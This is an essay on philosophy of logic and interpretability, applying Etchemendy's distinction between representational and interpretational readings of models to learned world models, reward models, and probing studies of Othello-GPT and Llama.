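# Whether learned world models and reward models represent the world or assign meanings to a system's outputs

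## Two ways to read a model

AI systems learn models of things. The network that steers a robot can learn a rough floor plan of the room, and chatbot developers train separate networks to score answers roughly as people would. Engineers usually want to know whether such a model is accurate. But they can't check it against the facts without first settling what it is about, which is often unclear for a learned model. When a system's output disagrees with the facts, the system may have the facts wrong, or its symbols may stand for something other than what its users suppose.

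John Etchemendy's *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990) argues that the models used in formal logic can be read in two ways. On the representational reading, different models represent different ways the world could be, while the meanings of the symbols stay fixed. On the interpretational reading, different models give the symbols different meanings, while the world stays fixed. Etchemendy was writing about formal languages, so applying his distinction to trained networks is an analogy, and it holds better in some places than in others.

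### What the word "model" covers

In logic, a model consists of a set of objects, called the domain, and a function that assigns an object to each name in a language and a set of objects to each predicate. (A predicate that relates two things, such as "is smaller than", gets a set of ordered pairs.) MacFarlane explains in *Philosophical Logic* that, beyond this, a logician needs only a definite rule for which sentences are true in which models. A model in this sense is a piece of set theory and doesn't in itself represent anything. Baumgartner, in *Exhibiting interpretational and representational validity*, warns against confusing it with a model in the ordinary scientific sense, which is an idealized picture or simulation of something.

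In machine learning, "model" most often refers to a whole trained network, a function that turns an input, such as a camera image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a motor command or the next word. To produce the output, the network computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which are its internal states. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations, and the content is what it represents, such as a dog's head. The essay shows that the two are easy to confuse, since influential papers on the insides of networks use the word "feature" sometimes for a neuron and sometimes for the fur or whiskers that the neuron responds to.

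A world model is the part of a trained system's internal state or computation that researchers take to stand for the state of its surroundings, or to predict how they change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model of the present state using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into an input, which the network turns into an internal state. A simple function then maps that state to the robot's position on a floor plan. A person could also get the position directly, by looking at the room and simplifying it. If both methods give the same position, the internal state contains a world model. In symbols, the condition is $\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$, where $w$ is the room, $\alpha$ is the camera, $f_1$ is the first part of the network, $g$ is the simple function and $\varphi$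 is the direct simplification.

Other researchers reserve the term "world model" for models that predict. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a world model takes the history of an agent's interactions with its environment, and optionally a list of possible actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment will change. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no consensus on the term. The team attributes part of the disagreement to two aims, understanding the present situation and predicting the next one, and a model can achieve one without the other. For example, a video generator may produce realistic futures but be unreliable for controlling a robot because it no longer tracks something hidden from view. Li and colleagues also caution that a network with "world model" in its name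 may not contain one in their sense.

A reward model is a trained network that gives a response a single number. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a language model processes a prompt followed by a response, and one extra layer of weights $W$ turns the internal state $h$ at the end of that text into a score, $r = hW$. In the paper's example, which asks what mitochondria do in a cell, a short, correct answer about generating energy scores 1.23, while a long-winded one that credits mitochondria with building proteins scores −0.92. These scores have no natural unit. Training fits the difference between two scores to people's preferences, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score has no built-in meaning as a probability.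 Some newer reward models, such as the one in *IRPM* (2026), generate a written critique before the score.

### Four objects, two logical models

Baumgartner illustrates Etchemendy's distinction with a small example called Mary's world. From left to right, it holds a cube, a cylinder, a torus (a ring) and a sphere. The cube and the cylinder are wooden, the torus and the sphere are marble, and each object is smaller than the one to its right. The language for describing this world has two names (a and b), two predicates (F and G) and one relation (R). Here are two logical models for that language, M1 and M2, over the same four objects.

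| Symbol | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | the cube | the sphere |
| b | the torus | the cylinder |
| F | cube, cylinder | torus, sphere |
| G | torus, sphere | cube, cylinder |
| R | every pair in the order cube, cylinder, torus, sphere | every pair in the reverse order |

The sentence "Fa and Gb and Rab" is true in both M1 and M2. In M1, a names the cube, which is in the set for F; b names the torus, which is in the set for G; and the pair (cube, torus) is in the set for R. In M2, a names the sphere, which is in the set for F; b names the cylinder, which is in the set for G; and the pair (sphere, cylinder) is in the set for R.

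None of this settles what the sentence means. On the interpretational reading, we consider only Mary's world. Under M1, F applies to the wooden things, so F means "is wooden", and likewise R means "is smaller than". The sentence means that object 1 is wooden, object 3 is marble, and object 1 is smaller than object 3. Under M2, F applies to the marble things, so F means "is marble", G means "is wooden" and R means "is larger than". The sentence then means that object 4 is marble, object 2 is wooden, and object 4 is larger than object 2. This is a different claim, though it is also true of Mary's world.

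Under the representational reading, the dictionary stays fixed, so F means "is wooden" throughout. M2 puts the torus and the sphere under F, so it must represent a world in which they are wooden, which Baumgartner calls Helge's world. In that world, the sphere and the cube have swapped position, size and material, and so have the cylinder and the torus. The sentence still means that object 1 is wooden, object 3 is marble, and object 1 is smaller than object 3. This is also true in Helge's world, where object 1 is the sphere and object 3 is the cylinder.

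Every sentence of the language, not just this one, has the same truth value in M1 and M2, because swapping the cube with the sphere and the cylinder with the torus throughout M1 produces M2. Nothing said in the language could therefore reveal which of the two was in use. This match depends on changing all five symbols together. If F alone takes its set from M2 while the other symbols keep their interpretations from M1, the sentence is false, because F's set then contains only the torus and the sphere, not the cube.

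What a predicate applies to depends on both its meaning and the state of the world. MacFarlane (2000), in *What is Modeled by Truth in All Models?*, gives the example "there are winged dogs". A genetic engineer could make this sentence true by producing some, and a change in the meaning of a word could make it true without any new dogs. Read (1994), in *Formal and Material Consequence*, repeats Etchemendy's reminder that if "snow" came to mean grass, the sentence "snow is white" would be false, but snow would still be white. The difference between changing the world and changing what a word means also affects which arguments count as valid.

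### The locked door

Suppose an automated system in a warehouse displays a message about each door, based on a sensor on the lock. Door 1 is bolted, and its lock works. The lock on door 2 is broken, so anyone can push the door open, but its sensor still reads "locked". Door 3 is open, and its sensor reads "open". The system displays "the door is locked" for door 2.

In its dictionary sense, "locked" applies only to door 1, but the system's messages apply it to doors 1 and 2. As with the sets for F in M1 and M2, the difference can come from the facts or from the meaning. On the representational reading, "locked" has its English meaning and the system's picture fits a different warehouse, where the lock on door 2 works, so the message about door 2 is false. On the interpretational reading, the picture is of this warehouse, and the system's word "locked" means that the sensor reads locked. The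 message is then true, and a guard who takes it to mean that door 2 is locked has mistranslated it.

The Physical Intelligence Team define world models using the standard formal description of an agent and its environment, which accommodates both meanings of "locked". The environment is in a hidden state, which the agent must infer from a partial observation. The bolt is part of the hidden state, and the sensor reading is an observation. The dispute is over whether "locked" refers to the bolt or the reading.

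The right repair depends on which reading is correct. If the system has a false picture of the door, better evidence should help, such as a second sensor on the door frame. But if "locked" means that the lock sensor reads locked, the system may learn a lot about the door from the new sensor and still display the same message. In that case, the guard needs a different translation, or the developers need to retrain the system's use of the word. We can't tell from a single message which diagnosis is right, but other messages can provide evidence. Suppose the system also displays "nobody can get through door 2 without a key". To keep the interpretational reading, we would have to find new meanings for "get through" or "key" as well, much as all the symbols in M2 had to change together. This gets less plausible with each further sentence, although M1 and M2 show that a thorough enough reinterpretation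 can leave every sentence true.

Real networks raise the same problem. Li and colleagues discuss an older network, trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was favorable. They treat the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. Suppose the neuron registers "favorable" for a review full of sarcastic praise. Whether that is an error depends on whether the neuron represents the writer's opinion or only the wording of the review.

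A published example shows the ambiguity in reward models. Huo and colleagues observe that the winning answer about mitochondria was both more accurate and more concise, so the two scores do not show which quality the reward model was responding to. A high score for a terse wrong answer would be a mistake if the score represents the answer's quality, but correct if it represents brevity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotators were going by on the training examples. Taken literally, this description leaves little room for error, because even the terse wrong answer's high score would be correct if the annotators had gone by brevity.

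### Facts or meanings, owned or ascribed

This dispute is about whether the door message is wrong in its facts or in its meaning. It is easy to confuse with the question of whether the system has any content of its own, or only the content that an observer reads into it. Either answer to one question is consistent with either answer to the other.

| | The content belongs to the system | An interpreter ascribes the content |
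|---|---|---|
| The facts are at issue | The system's internal state is about the bolt, and it is wrong. | The interpretation that makes best sense of the system credits it with a false belief about the bolt. |
| The meanings are at issue | The system's own word "locked" is about the sensor. | The interpretation that makes best sense of the system translates "locked" as "the sensor reads locked". |

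Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation attributes to it. It is neutral between Etchemendy's two readings, though its name resembles that of the interpretational reading. An interpretationist can conclude that the warehouse system is mistaken about the bolt.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, separate these questions for the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. They work out which meanings one can assign to the network's mathematical parts and how those assignments fit together as the network computes. In their semantics, a vector refers to an object, and each position in the vector corresponds to a property. Their framework does not answer the further questions of under what conditions an internal state stands for anything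 and what gives it one content rather than another. For the warehouse system, one could write a semantics of this sort in which a position means "the bolt is across", or one in which the same position means "the sensor reads locked", without changing the network's arithmetic.

### Where the analogy strains

A logician can put any objects into the set for F, and only a decision to read M2 that way connects it to Helge's world. Training shaped the warehouse system's internal state, and a sensor on a particular door changes that state whether or not anyone looks at it. These connections may make one reading of a learned model more suitable than others without anyone choosing it, which cannot happen with a logical model. Philosophers disagree about how far such connections determine what a model represents.

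Logic also gives us either the world or the dictionary in advance. As Baumgartner sets out the two readings, the world exists independently of the models on the interpretational reading, and the dictionary does on the representational one. With a trained network, either can be missing. English provides a dictionary for the word "locked" on the screen, but none exists for the activations behind it. Researchers can't always describe the world, either. Li and colleagues point out that even for a network that classifies handwritten digits, the world includes various people with pens and paper, which is probably impossible to describe mathematically.

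Even in logic, the interpretational reading does not cover everything. Logical models can differ in their domains as well as in what they assign to the symbols, and Baumgartner argues that two models with different domains stand for different worlds on either reading. The choice between facts and meanings arises only when the objects are the same. Similarly, if a warehouse system's records list four doors and the building has three, a new meaning for "locked" does not account for the extra door. Facts and meanings can also vary together. MacFarlane discusses a combined approach, which he credits to Stewart Shapiro and William Hanson, that considers every possible meaning in every possible world. Something like it probably fits real systems best. The warehouse system's "locked" might mean that the sensor has read locked within the last minute, and the system might be wrong about that too because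 a signal arrived late.

The label "representational" can also mislead. Read complains that it suggests mental models, which Etchemendy's distinction does not need; the label means only that meanings stay fixed while situations vary. In AI the suggestion is hard to avoid, because the idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small working models of reality in their heads. But a network with a world model inside it does not necessarily fall under the representational reading. Even if the warehouse system held a detailed internal map of every door, the mark on door 2 could still be either a false record of the bolt or a true record of the sensor.

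## What follows from a statement under each reading

A guard who reads "the door is locked" usually wants to know something else, such as whether anyone can get in. Whether such a conclusion follows from the statement can depend on which of Etchemendy's two readings we use. Etchemendy distinguished them to criticize the standard definition of logical consequence, the relation between premises and a conclusion that follows from them by logic alone. He objected that this definition makes what follows depend on how many things exist and on which words keep their meanings. Both points affect what the guard can conclude, and logicians still dispute them.

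### Two kinds of validity

Textbooks call an argument valid if it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Baumgartner distinguishes two senses of "impossible" here. An argument is interpretationally valid if no permissible reinterpretation of its non-logical words, such as names and predicates, makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Logical words such as "not", "if" and "some" keep their meanings. An argument is representationally valid if there is no possible world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

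Baumgartner's example is "Clooney is a bachelor. Therefore, Clooney is an unmarried man." No possible world contains a bachelor who isn't an unmarried man, because that is what "bachelor" means, so the argument is representationally valid. To show that it is interpretationally invalid, Baumgartner lets "is an unmarried man" mean "is a woman", which makes the conclusion false and leaves the premise alone. (George Clooney has since married, so today we would also have to reinterpret "is a bachelor", perhaps as "is an actor", to get a true premise.)

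A reinterpretation can give a name the meaning of another name but not of a predicate, and it must give a word the same meaning everywhere it occurs. Without the second rule, even "Daryl is a mother. Therefore, Daryl is a mother" would be invalid, since we could change the meaning of "mother" only in the conclusion. Baumgartner gives no general definition of a permissible reinterpretation and assumes that anyone assessing an argument already has a sense of what is allowed.

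### Tarski's definition

The modern definition of consequence goes back to a 1936 essay by the logician Alfred Tarski. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* lists three features Tarski highlighted: consequence depends on the form of the sentences, it can be established without observation, and it involves some kind of necessity. The requirement about form excludes arguments like the one about Clooney. Gómez-Torrente's *Logical Consequence and Logical Expressions* gives the example "Some widows are merry; therefore, some women are merry". The conclusion seems to follow necessarily, but "Some widows are merry; therefore, some sofas are merry" has the same form and is a bad argument.

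If we test an argument's form by replacing its words and looking for a case with true premises and a false conclusion, the result depends on which words the language happens to have. MacFarlane imagines a language whose only predicates are "mammal", "dog", "Dachshund" and "animal". No exchange of these words makes "some mammals are dogs" false, though it is not a truth of logic. Tarski avoided this problem by varying the meanings of the words instead of the words themselves.

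The current form of the definition, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence, Model-Theoretic Conceptions of*, is that a sentence $X$ follows from a set of sentences $K$ if and only if $X$ is true in every logical model in which all the sentences in $K$ are true. A logical truth is a sentence that is true in every model. "Something is F" follows from "a is F", for example, because any model that makes the premise true assigns some object to a and puts that object in the set for F, so the set isn't empty. But "a is G" doesn't follow from "a is F", because a model with one object, which is in the set for F but not the set for G, makes the premise true and the conclusion false.

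The definition leaves open what a model represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006), most logicians take a model to represent an assignment of meanings, which is the interpretational reading. Etchemendy attributes this reading to Tarski and directs the objection at it.

### Etchemendy's objection

On the interpretational reading, the world stays fixed, so a name can only stand for something that actually exists. The sentence "there are at least two things" contains only logical words. If "things" always covers everything that exists, no reinterpretation can make the sentence false, and it counts as a logical truth only because the world contains more than one thing.

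This example fails if the domain can vary, since the sentence is false in a domain of one object. Etchemendy held that Tarski's 1936 definition kept the domain fixed. Gómez-Torrente (1996), in *Tarski on Logical Consequence*, argues that it did not, and *Rereading Tarski on Logical Consequence* (2009) replies to later defenders of Etchemendy's view. But this historical question doesn't settle the matter, because Etchemendy has another example that works even with varying domains:

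$$[\forall x \forall y \forall z\,((Rxy \wedge Ryz) \to Rxz) \wedge \forall x\, \neg Rxx] \to \exists x \forall y\, \neg Ryx$$

The part in square brackets requires that if x bears R to y and y bears R to z, then x bears R to z, and that nothing bears R to itself. The whole sentence means that if R meets these conditions, there is something to which nothing bears R. If R means "is smaller than" in Mary's world, the sentence is true, because nothing there is smaller than the cube. It is also true in every other finite domain, whatever R means. But it is false of the integers if R means "is less than", because for every integer there is a smaller one.

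Now suppose that only finitely many things exist. Then no reinterpretation over existing things makes the sentence false, so it is a logical truth on the interpretational account. Yet someone could consistently believe that there are finitely many things and deny that the sentence is a logical truth. Etchemendy concludes that "logically true" doesn't mean "true under every reinterpretation". His argument concerns the meaning of the term, so, as MacFarlane stresses, it doesn't require that the world is finite, or even that it could be. The definition might still pick out the right sentences.

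The warehouse has only three doors, so the guard is in the finite case. Suppose the system's log uses an unfamiliar code word for a relation between doors. The guard knows only that no door bears the relation to itself, and that if one door bears it to a second and the second bears it to a third, the first also bears it to the third. The guard can conclude that there is a door to which no door bears the relation. This holds whatever the code word means, but it depends on the warehouse having finitely many doors.

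Etchemendy's other complaint is about which words keep their meanings. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" keep theirs, the argument about Clooney becomes interpretationally valid. If all words keep theirs, nothing is left to reinterpret, and every argument is valid unless it actually has true premises and a false conclusion. "Snow is white; therefore, Paris is in France" would then be valid.

Tarski later proposed that a word is logical if its set stays the same however we swap the objects in the domain, and the philosopher Gila Sher has defended a similar test. The swap that turned M1 into M2 changes the set for "is wooden", but not the set for "is identical to", which still pairs each object with itself. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "male widow" also passes this test, since its set is empty in every domain, and nobody considers it a logical word. Gómez-Torrente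 thinks that logicians really choose logical words by vague, practical criteria, such as whether a word is useful in reasoning about any subject. These criteria aren't arbitrary, but they leave borderline cases, so part of Etchemendy's complaint stands.

### The replies

Some defenders of Tarski reply that his definition doesn't have to capture what "logically true" means. MacFarlane notes that Gómez-Torrente and Greg Ray have argued that Tarski never intended it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Tarski's definition to the standard mathematical definition of a computable function. The ordinary idea of computability is about what someone could work out given unlimited time and paper, but the mathematical definition is stated only in terms of arithmetic. Mathematicians accept it because it picks out the right functions.

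For first-order logic, which has "all" and "some" for objects but not for properties, there is an argument that Tarski's definition picks out the right sentences. It comes from the logician Georg Kreisel and has three steps:

$$\text{provable} \Rightarrow \text{logically true} \Rightarrow \text{true in all models} \Rightarrow \text{provable}$$

The first step holds if we choose only axioms and rules that we recognize as logically correct. The second holds because, if a sentence is false in some model, we can use that model to give its words meanings that make it false, which is impossible for a logical truth. The third is Gödel's completeness theorem. Since the chain ends where it started, all three descriptions apply to the same sentences. The argument strongly supports Tarski's definition in simple cases, such as messages about doors, though some philosophers have objected to it.

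The argument doesn't extend to second-order logic, which also applies "all" and "some" to properties, because no set of axioms and rules proves every second-order sentence that is true in all models. Etchemendy uses a pair of second-order sentences about the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is intermediate in size between the whole numbers and the real numbers. One is true in all models if the hypothesis is true, and the other if it is false. So one of them is a logical truth by Tarski's definition, though neither seems to be true just because of what its logical words mean. Gómez-Torrente doubts an assumption behind this objection, that a sentence can be true because of its logical words only if the claim that it is true in all models is itself true by meaning alone. Gómez-Torrente (1998), in *Logical truth and Tarskian logical truth*, adds that logicians have good reason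 to keep such a well-established definition until its critics produce a clear case where it fails. This is a fair answer to the charge that the definition picks out the wrong sentences, but it leaves the question of meaning open.

Other replies change what the models represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sher takes the claim that a certain model exists to mean that a certain structure is possible. If so, truth in all models already involves necessity, and the number of things that happen to exist doesn't matter. Etchemendy answered in 2008 that Sher's argument relies on too narrow a view of the necessity involved. Antonsen (2019), in *Logical Truth*, doubts that Sher's "formal" possibility differs from the more familiar kinds.

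Shapiro's approach of varying worlds and meanings together also makes the actual number of things irrelevant, because the sentence about R is false in some possible world with infinitely many things. MacFarlane replies that we can adapt Etchemendy's argument by imagining someone who believes there couldn't be infinitely many things. This person would think the sentence about R is true in every possible world under every interpretation, but could still deny that it is a truth of logic. We could avoid this by counting every logically possible world, but then the definition of logical truth would presuppose a notion of logical possibility. As Antonsen reports, Shapiro accepts that people who think everything is finite can't use this theory of models.

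MacFarlane answers that a word's range of possible meanings depends on what kind of word it is, not on what exists or could exist. He compares this to latitude and longitude. A ship's coordinates depend only on where it is, but the coordinate system determines which coordinates there are, regardless of where ships can go. Similarly, our concept of an object allows names to have infinitely many possible referents, even if the world must be finite. Someone who thinks the concept rules out infinitely many referents should accept the sentence about R as a logical truth, and MacFarlane thinks that is the right result. Antonsen develops the idea by treating a model as a possible set of rules for what words contribute in different contexts.

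Of these replies, MacFarlane's seems to deal best with the objection about how many things exist. It also means we need to know what kinds of words a statement contains before we can work out what follows from it.

### Testing "the door is locked"

Grammar can make a general statement look like a statement about one thing, as in Baumgartner's example "The whale is a mammal", which is about all whales. In a manual, "the door is locked" might similarly mean that every door is locked. It would then not imply that something is locked, because it would also be true of a building with no doors. The message for door 2 is about a particular door, so we can treat "the door" as a name, a, and "is locked" as a predicate, F.

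Suppose also that in English "locked" means "fastened so that only the key will open it". This is stricter than ordinary usage, since people call a door locked even if a burglar could pick the lock. The table shows which conclusions follow from "the door is locked".

| Conclusion | Survives every reinterpretation? | True in every world where the door is locked? | Extra premises about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
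| Something is locked | Yes | Yes | None |
| The door is locked or the alarm is on | Yes | Yes | None |
| The door cannot be opened without the key | No | Yes | None, given the strict definition |
| The stock is safe | No | No | The stock is behind this door, there is no other way in, no thief has the key, nothing inside can damage the stock |

"Something is locked" follows because "something is F" follows from "a is F". If "locked" means that the sensor reads locked, then the sensor on something reads locked. This inference assumes that every name stands for something. Antonsen gives a sentence of the same form, "If Bucephalus is a horse, something is a horse", as an example of a logical truth in standard logic that some other logics reject. If the system had a record for a fourth door that didn't exist, the guard couldn't safely infer "something is locked" from "door 4 is locked".

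The conclusion about the key is like the one about Clooney. Under the strict definition of "locked", no possible world has a locked door that opens without the key. But if "locked" means that the sensor reads locked, door 2 is a counterexample because its lock is broken. Under the looser, everyday meaning, the conclusion isn't even representationally valid, and the guard needs further premises, for example that nobody can pick the lock or break down the door.

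"The stock is safe" fails on both counts. The door can be locked in a world where a thief comes in through the skylight. To get this conclusion, the guard has to add premises, such as "if the door is locked, the stock is safe". Together with the message, this makes the argument valid under both readings:

$$Fa,\; Fa \to Hb \;\vdash\; Hb$$

Here b is the stock and H is "is safe". But the argument is valid only if "locked" means the same thing in both premises. If the system's "locked" means that the sensor reads locked and the guard's means that the bolt is across, we need a different letter, G, for the guard's word. The premises are then $Fa$ and $Ga \to Hb$, and $Hb$ doesn't follow from them. For door 2, the message and the guard's premise could both be true while the stock is in danger.

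### Reading without a dictionary

A guard who doesn't know what the system means by its words can rely only on conclusions that follow under every permitted interpretation of them. The actual meaning is one of those interpretations, so an argument that works for all of them works for the actual meaning too. Gómez-Torrente writes that we can draw such a conclusion "without worry that it will be false if the premises are true". The guard still has to know that the message is true in the system's own sense.

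The guard may also want to plan for nights when the facts are different. The guard then needs conclusions that hold for every meaning in every possible world, as on Shapiro's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Vann McGee has argued that every possible structure, even one made of things that don't exist, has an exact copy built from sets. If McGee is right, an argument that has no counterexample in any model has none in any possible world, so the guard doesn't need a separate test.

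The guard learns little from these conclusions. "Something is locked" is still in the system's vocabulary, so it shows only that something has the property the system labels "locked". Contradictions are more useful. If the system displays "door 2 is locked" and "nothing is locked" at the same time, and "locked" has the same meaning in both, then at least one message is false under any translation, and the guard can detect the error without knowing what the word means.

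A guard usually knows something about the system's vocabulary. Suppose the manual leaves only two possible meanings for "locked", that the bolt is across or that the sensor reads locked, and every door with a bolt or a sensor also has a handle. The guard can then conclude from the message that the door has a handle, because this follows on both meanings. The manual has shortened the list of permissible reinterpretations. For the guard, Etchemendy's question about which words to hold fixed is a question about which of the system's words have known meanings.

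The guard also has to assume that the system uses "some", "not" and "if" in the usual way. Logicians can stipulate this for a formal language, but for a trained network we need evidence from how it uses those words, including experiments on whether its other outputs agree with what follows from its statements.

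## Reading content off internal states, and why the translation must be restricted

A guard can check a message on a screen against the door, but the activations that produced the message don't come with a known interpretation. To find out what they are about, researchers usually train a second, much smaller function to translate them into terms that people use. If the translation works, the network may contain a representation of the world. But a flexible enough function can get the right answers from almost any internal states, and in that case the representation comes from the function rather than the network.

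### Probes and interventions

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of the squares played, without the rules or a board, and learned to predict the next one. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that opened with C5, which is a quarter of all possible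 games.

To find out whether the network's internal states contained the board, the researchers trained probes. They ran games through the network and saved its internal state after each move, a list of 512 numbers at each layer. An ordinary program worked out the actual board from the same moves, so each saved state could be labeled by whether a given square was black, white or empty. They fitted the probe to 80% of the labeled states and tested it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies the 512 numbers by a table of weights, adds up the results to get a score for each label, and picks the label with the highest score. A non-linear probe adds a small layer between the 512 numbers and the scores. Training a probe doesn't change the network. As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe on a network with random weights, since even a random network passes along some information about the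 moves.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the internal state. If the probe's output for E6 was "white", for example, they adjusted the state's 512 numbers little by little until the output was "black", then ran the rest of the network on the altered numbers. They repeated the change at each later layer, because later layers also draw on information from before the change. If the network uses this information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

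After the intervention, the predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly. Over 1,000 test positions, they averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

### What makes a translation informative

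Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, which they illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner, generalizes this procedure. For Othello, the world is the game, the simplified picture is a board with one of three labels on each square, and the probe is the simple function $g$ that computes this picture from the internal state.

Without the word "simple", the definition would be empty, because we could choose any function $g$ and define $\varphi$, the direct simplification of the world, to give whatever picture $g$ outputs. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For $g$, these might be linear functions. For $\varphi$, when nobody can describe the world mathematically, they might be descriptions that a person can readily understand.

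They also count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function computes the same model directly from the input. Whether a square is empty fails this test, since it depends only on whether the square appears in the list of moves. Disc colors are harder to compute because moves can flip the discs. The condition also applies to claims about large language models. Statistics about which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a linear probe that finds the locations of cities inside a language model doesn't by itself show that the network learned them.

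A world model counts as causal if the picture predicts how some aspect of the output will change. In symbols, $h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$, where $z$ is the internal state, $f_2$ is the rest of the network, $h$ picks out the aspect of the output, and $\varphi_2$ predicts that aspect from the picture $g(z)$. The network trained on Amazon reviews produced negative text when researchers fixed the neuron tracking favorable reviews to zero, and positive text when they fixed it to one. The neuron determined the tone but not the exact characters, so the model was causal but not complete. Li and colleagues also want the world model to be "emergent", meaning that no simple function recovers it from the output, because otherwise the task has practically forced the network to have it.

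### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the 2022 study, linear probes for color mislabeled at least 20% of squares, against about 27% for the random network. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but on the random network they did hardly better than linear ones. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the non-linear probe itself may have computed the board.

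In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) went back to linear probes and changed the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy of each probe at its best layer.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
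| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Suppose the internal state contains one number for whose disc it is (+1 for mine, −1 for yours) and another for whose turn it is (+1 for black, −1 for white). The color of the disc is the product of the two, with +1 for black. The disc is black in the cases (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and white in the cases (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Each pair of cases adds up to (0, 0), so any weighted sum has the same average over the black cases as over the white ones, and no cutoff can separate them. A non-linear probe can compute the product. If Othello-GPT works this way, the non-linear probe itself computed only the last step, from ownership to color.

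The new labels also made interventions easier. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the internal state at each layer to turn "yours" into "mine", instead of making many small adjustments. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 for no intervention.

It is less clear whether they discovered categories the network already used or supplied their own. Some evidence comes from parts of the network that nobody had fitted to the labels. Certain attention heads, which carry information from one move to another, attend only to every other move, so they pick out either the current player's moves or the opponent's. The vector for "mine" also has the same effect on every turn, whereas its effect in terms of black and white would alternate. These facts make it hard to believe that the categories exist only in the probe.

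The probe's weights don't determine what we should call its labels. "Mine" could be replaced by "the same color as the disc about to be played", which applies to exactly the same discs in every position but doesn't refer to players or ownership. A probe trained with that label would have identical weights. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks. In their example, a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons equals the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of the distance or a linear representation of the squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

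The choice of labels can even change how many mistakes we count in the same internal state for the same board. A player with no legal move in Othello has to pass, and Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no symbol for a pass. Suppose the network misses a pass and so has the wrong player to move, but otherwise tracks the game perfectly. If we translate its internal state into "mine" and "yours", every disc is wrong. If we translate it into colors, using the network's own record of whose turn it is, every disc is right and the turn is the only mistake.

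### Later tests

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe with the relative labels succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the original network against a stricter baseline, which is how much of the board one can predict from where discs were placed, without working out any flips. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below this baseline, while the one for mine and theirs scored 98.6%, 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. This comparison is better evidence than the raw accuracies because flips are the part of the game that requires a model of the board.

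The network seems to use its model of the board alongside some shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing a two-step procedure, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Their interventions still worked in that half of the game, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988, which suggests that the network still uses the board there.

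In natural language, it is harder to tell a model of the world from a record of the words. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly. On its own this shows little, since "above" is a word in the sentence and a simple function of the input could find it too. By the standard of Li and colleagues, the probes could succeed without the model having learned anything.

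If the network represents space, its vectors for "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions. At layer 24, "left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" were 63 degrees off and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off. Tehenan and colleagues then projected the vectors onto the few directions along which they varied most, and all three pairs came within about 12 degrees of being opposites. But the projection is part of the translation, and vectors line up more easily in a few dimensions than in thousands. They also steered the network by adding relation vectors to its internal state, and concluded that it uses this space for its predictions. But they measured success by matching words in the output, so the vectors might still be about the word "above" rather than a position in space.

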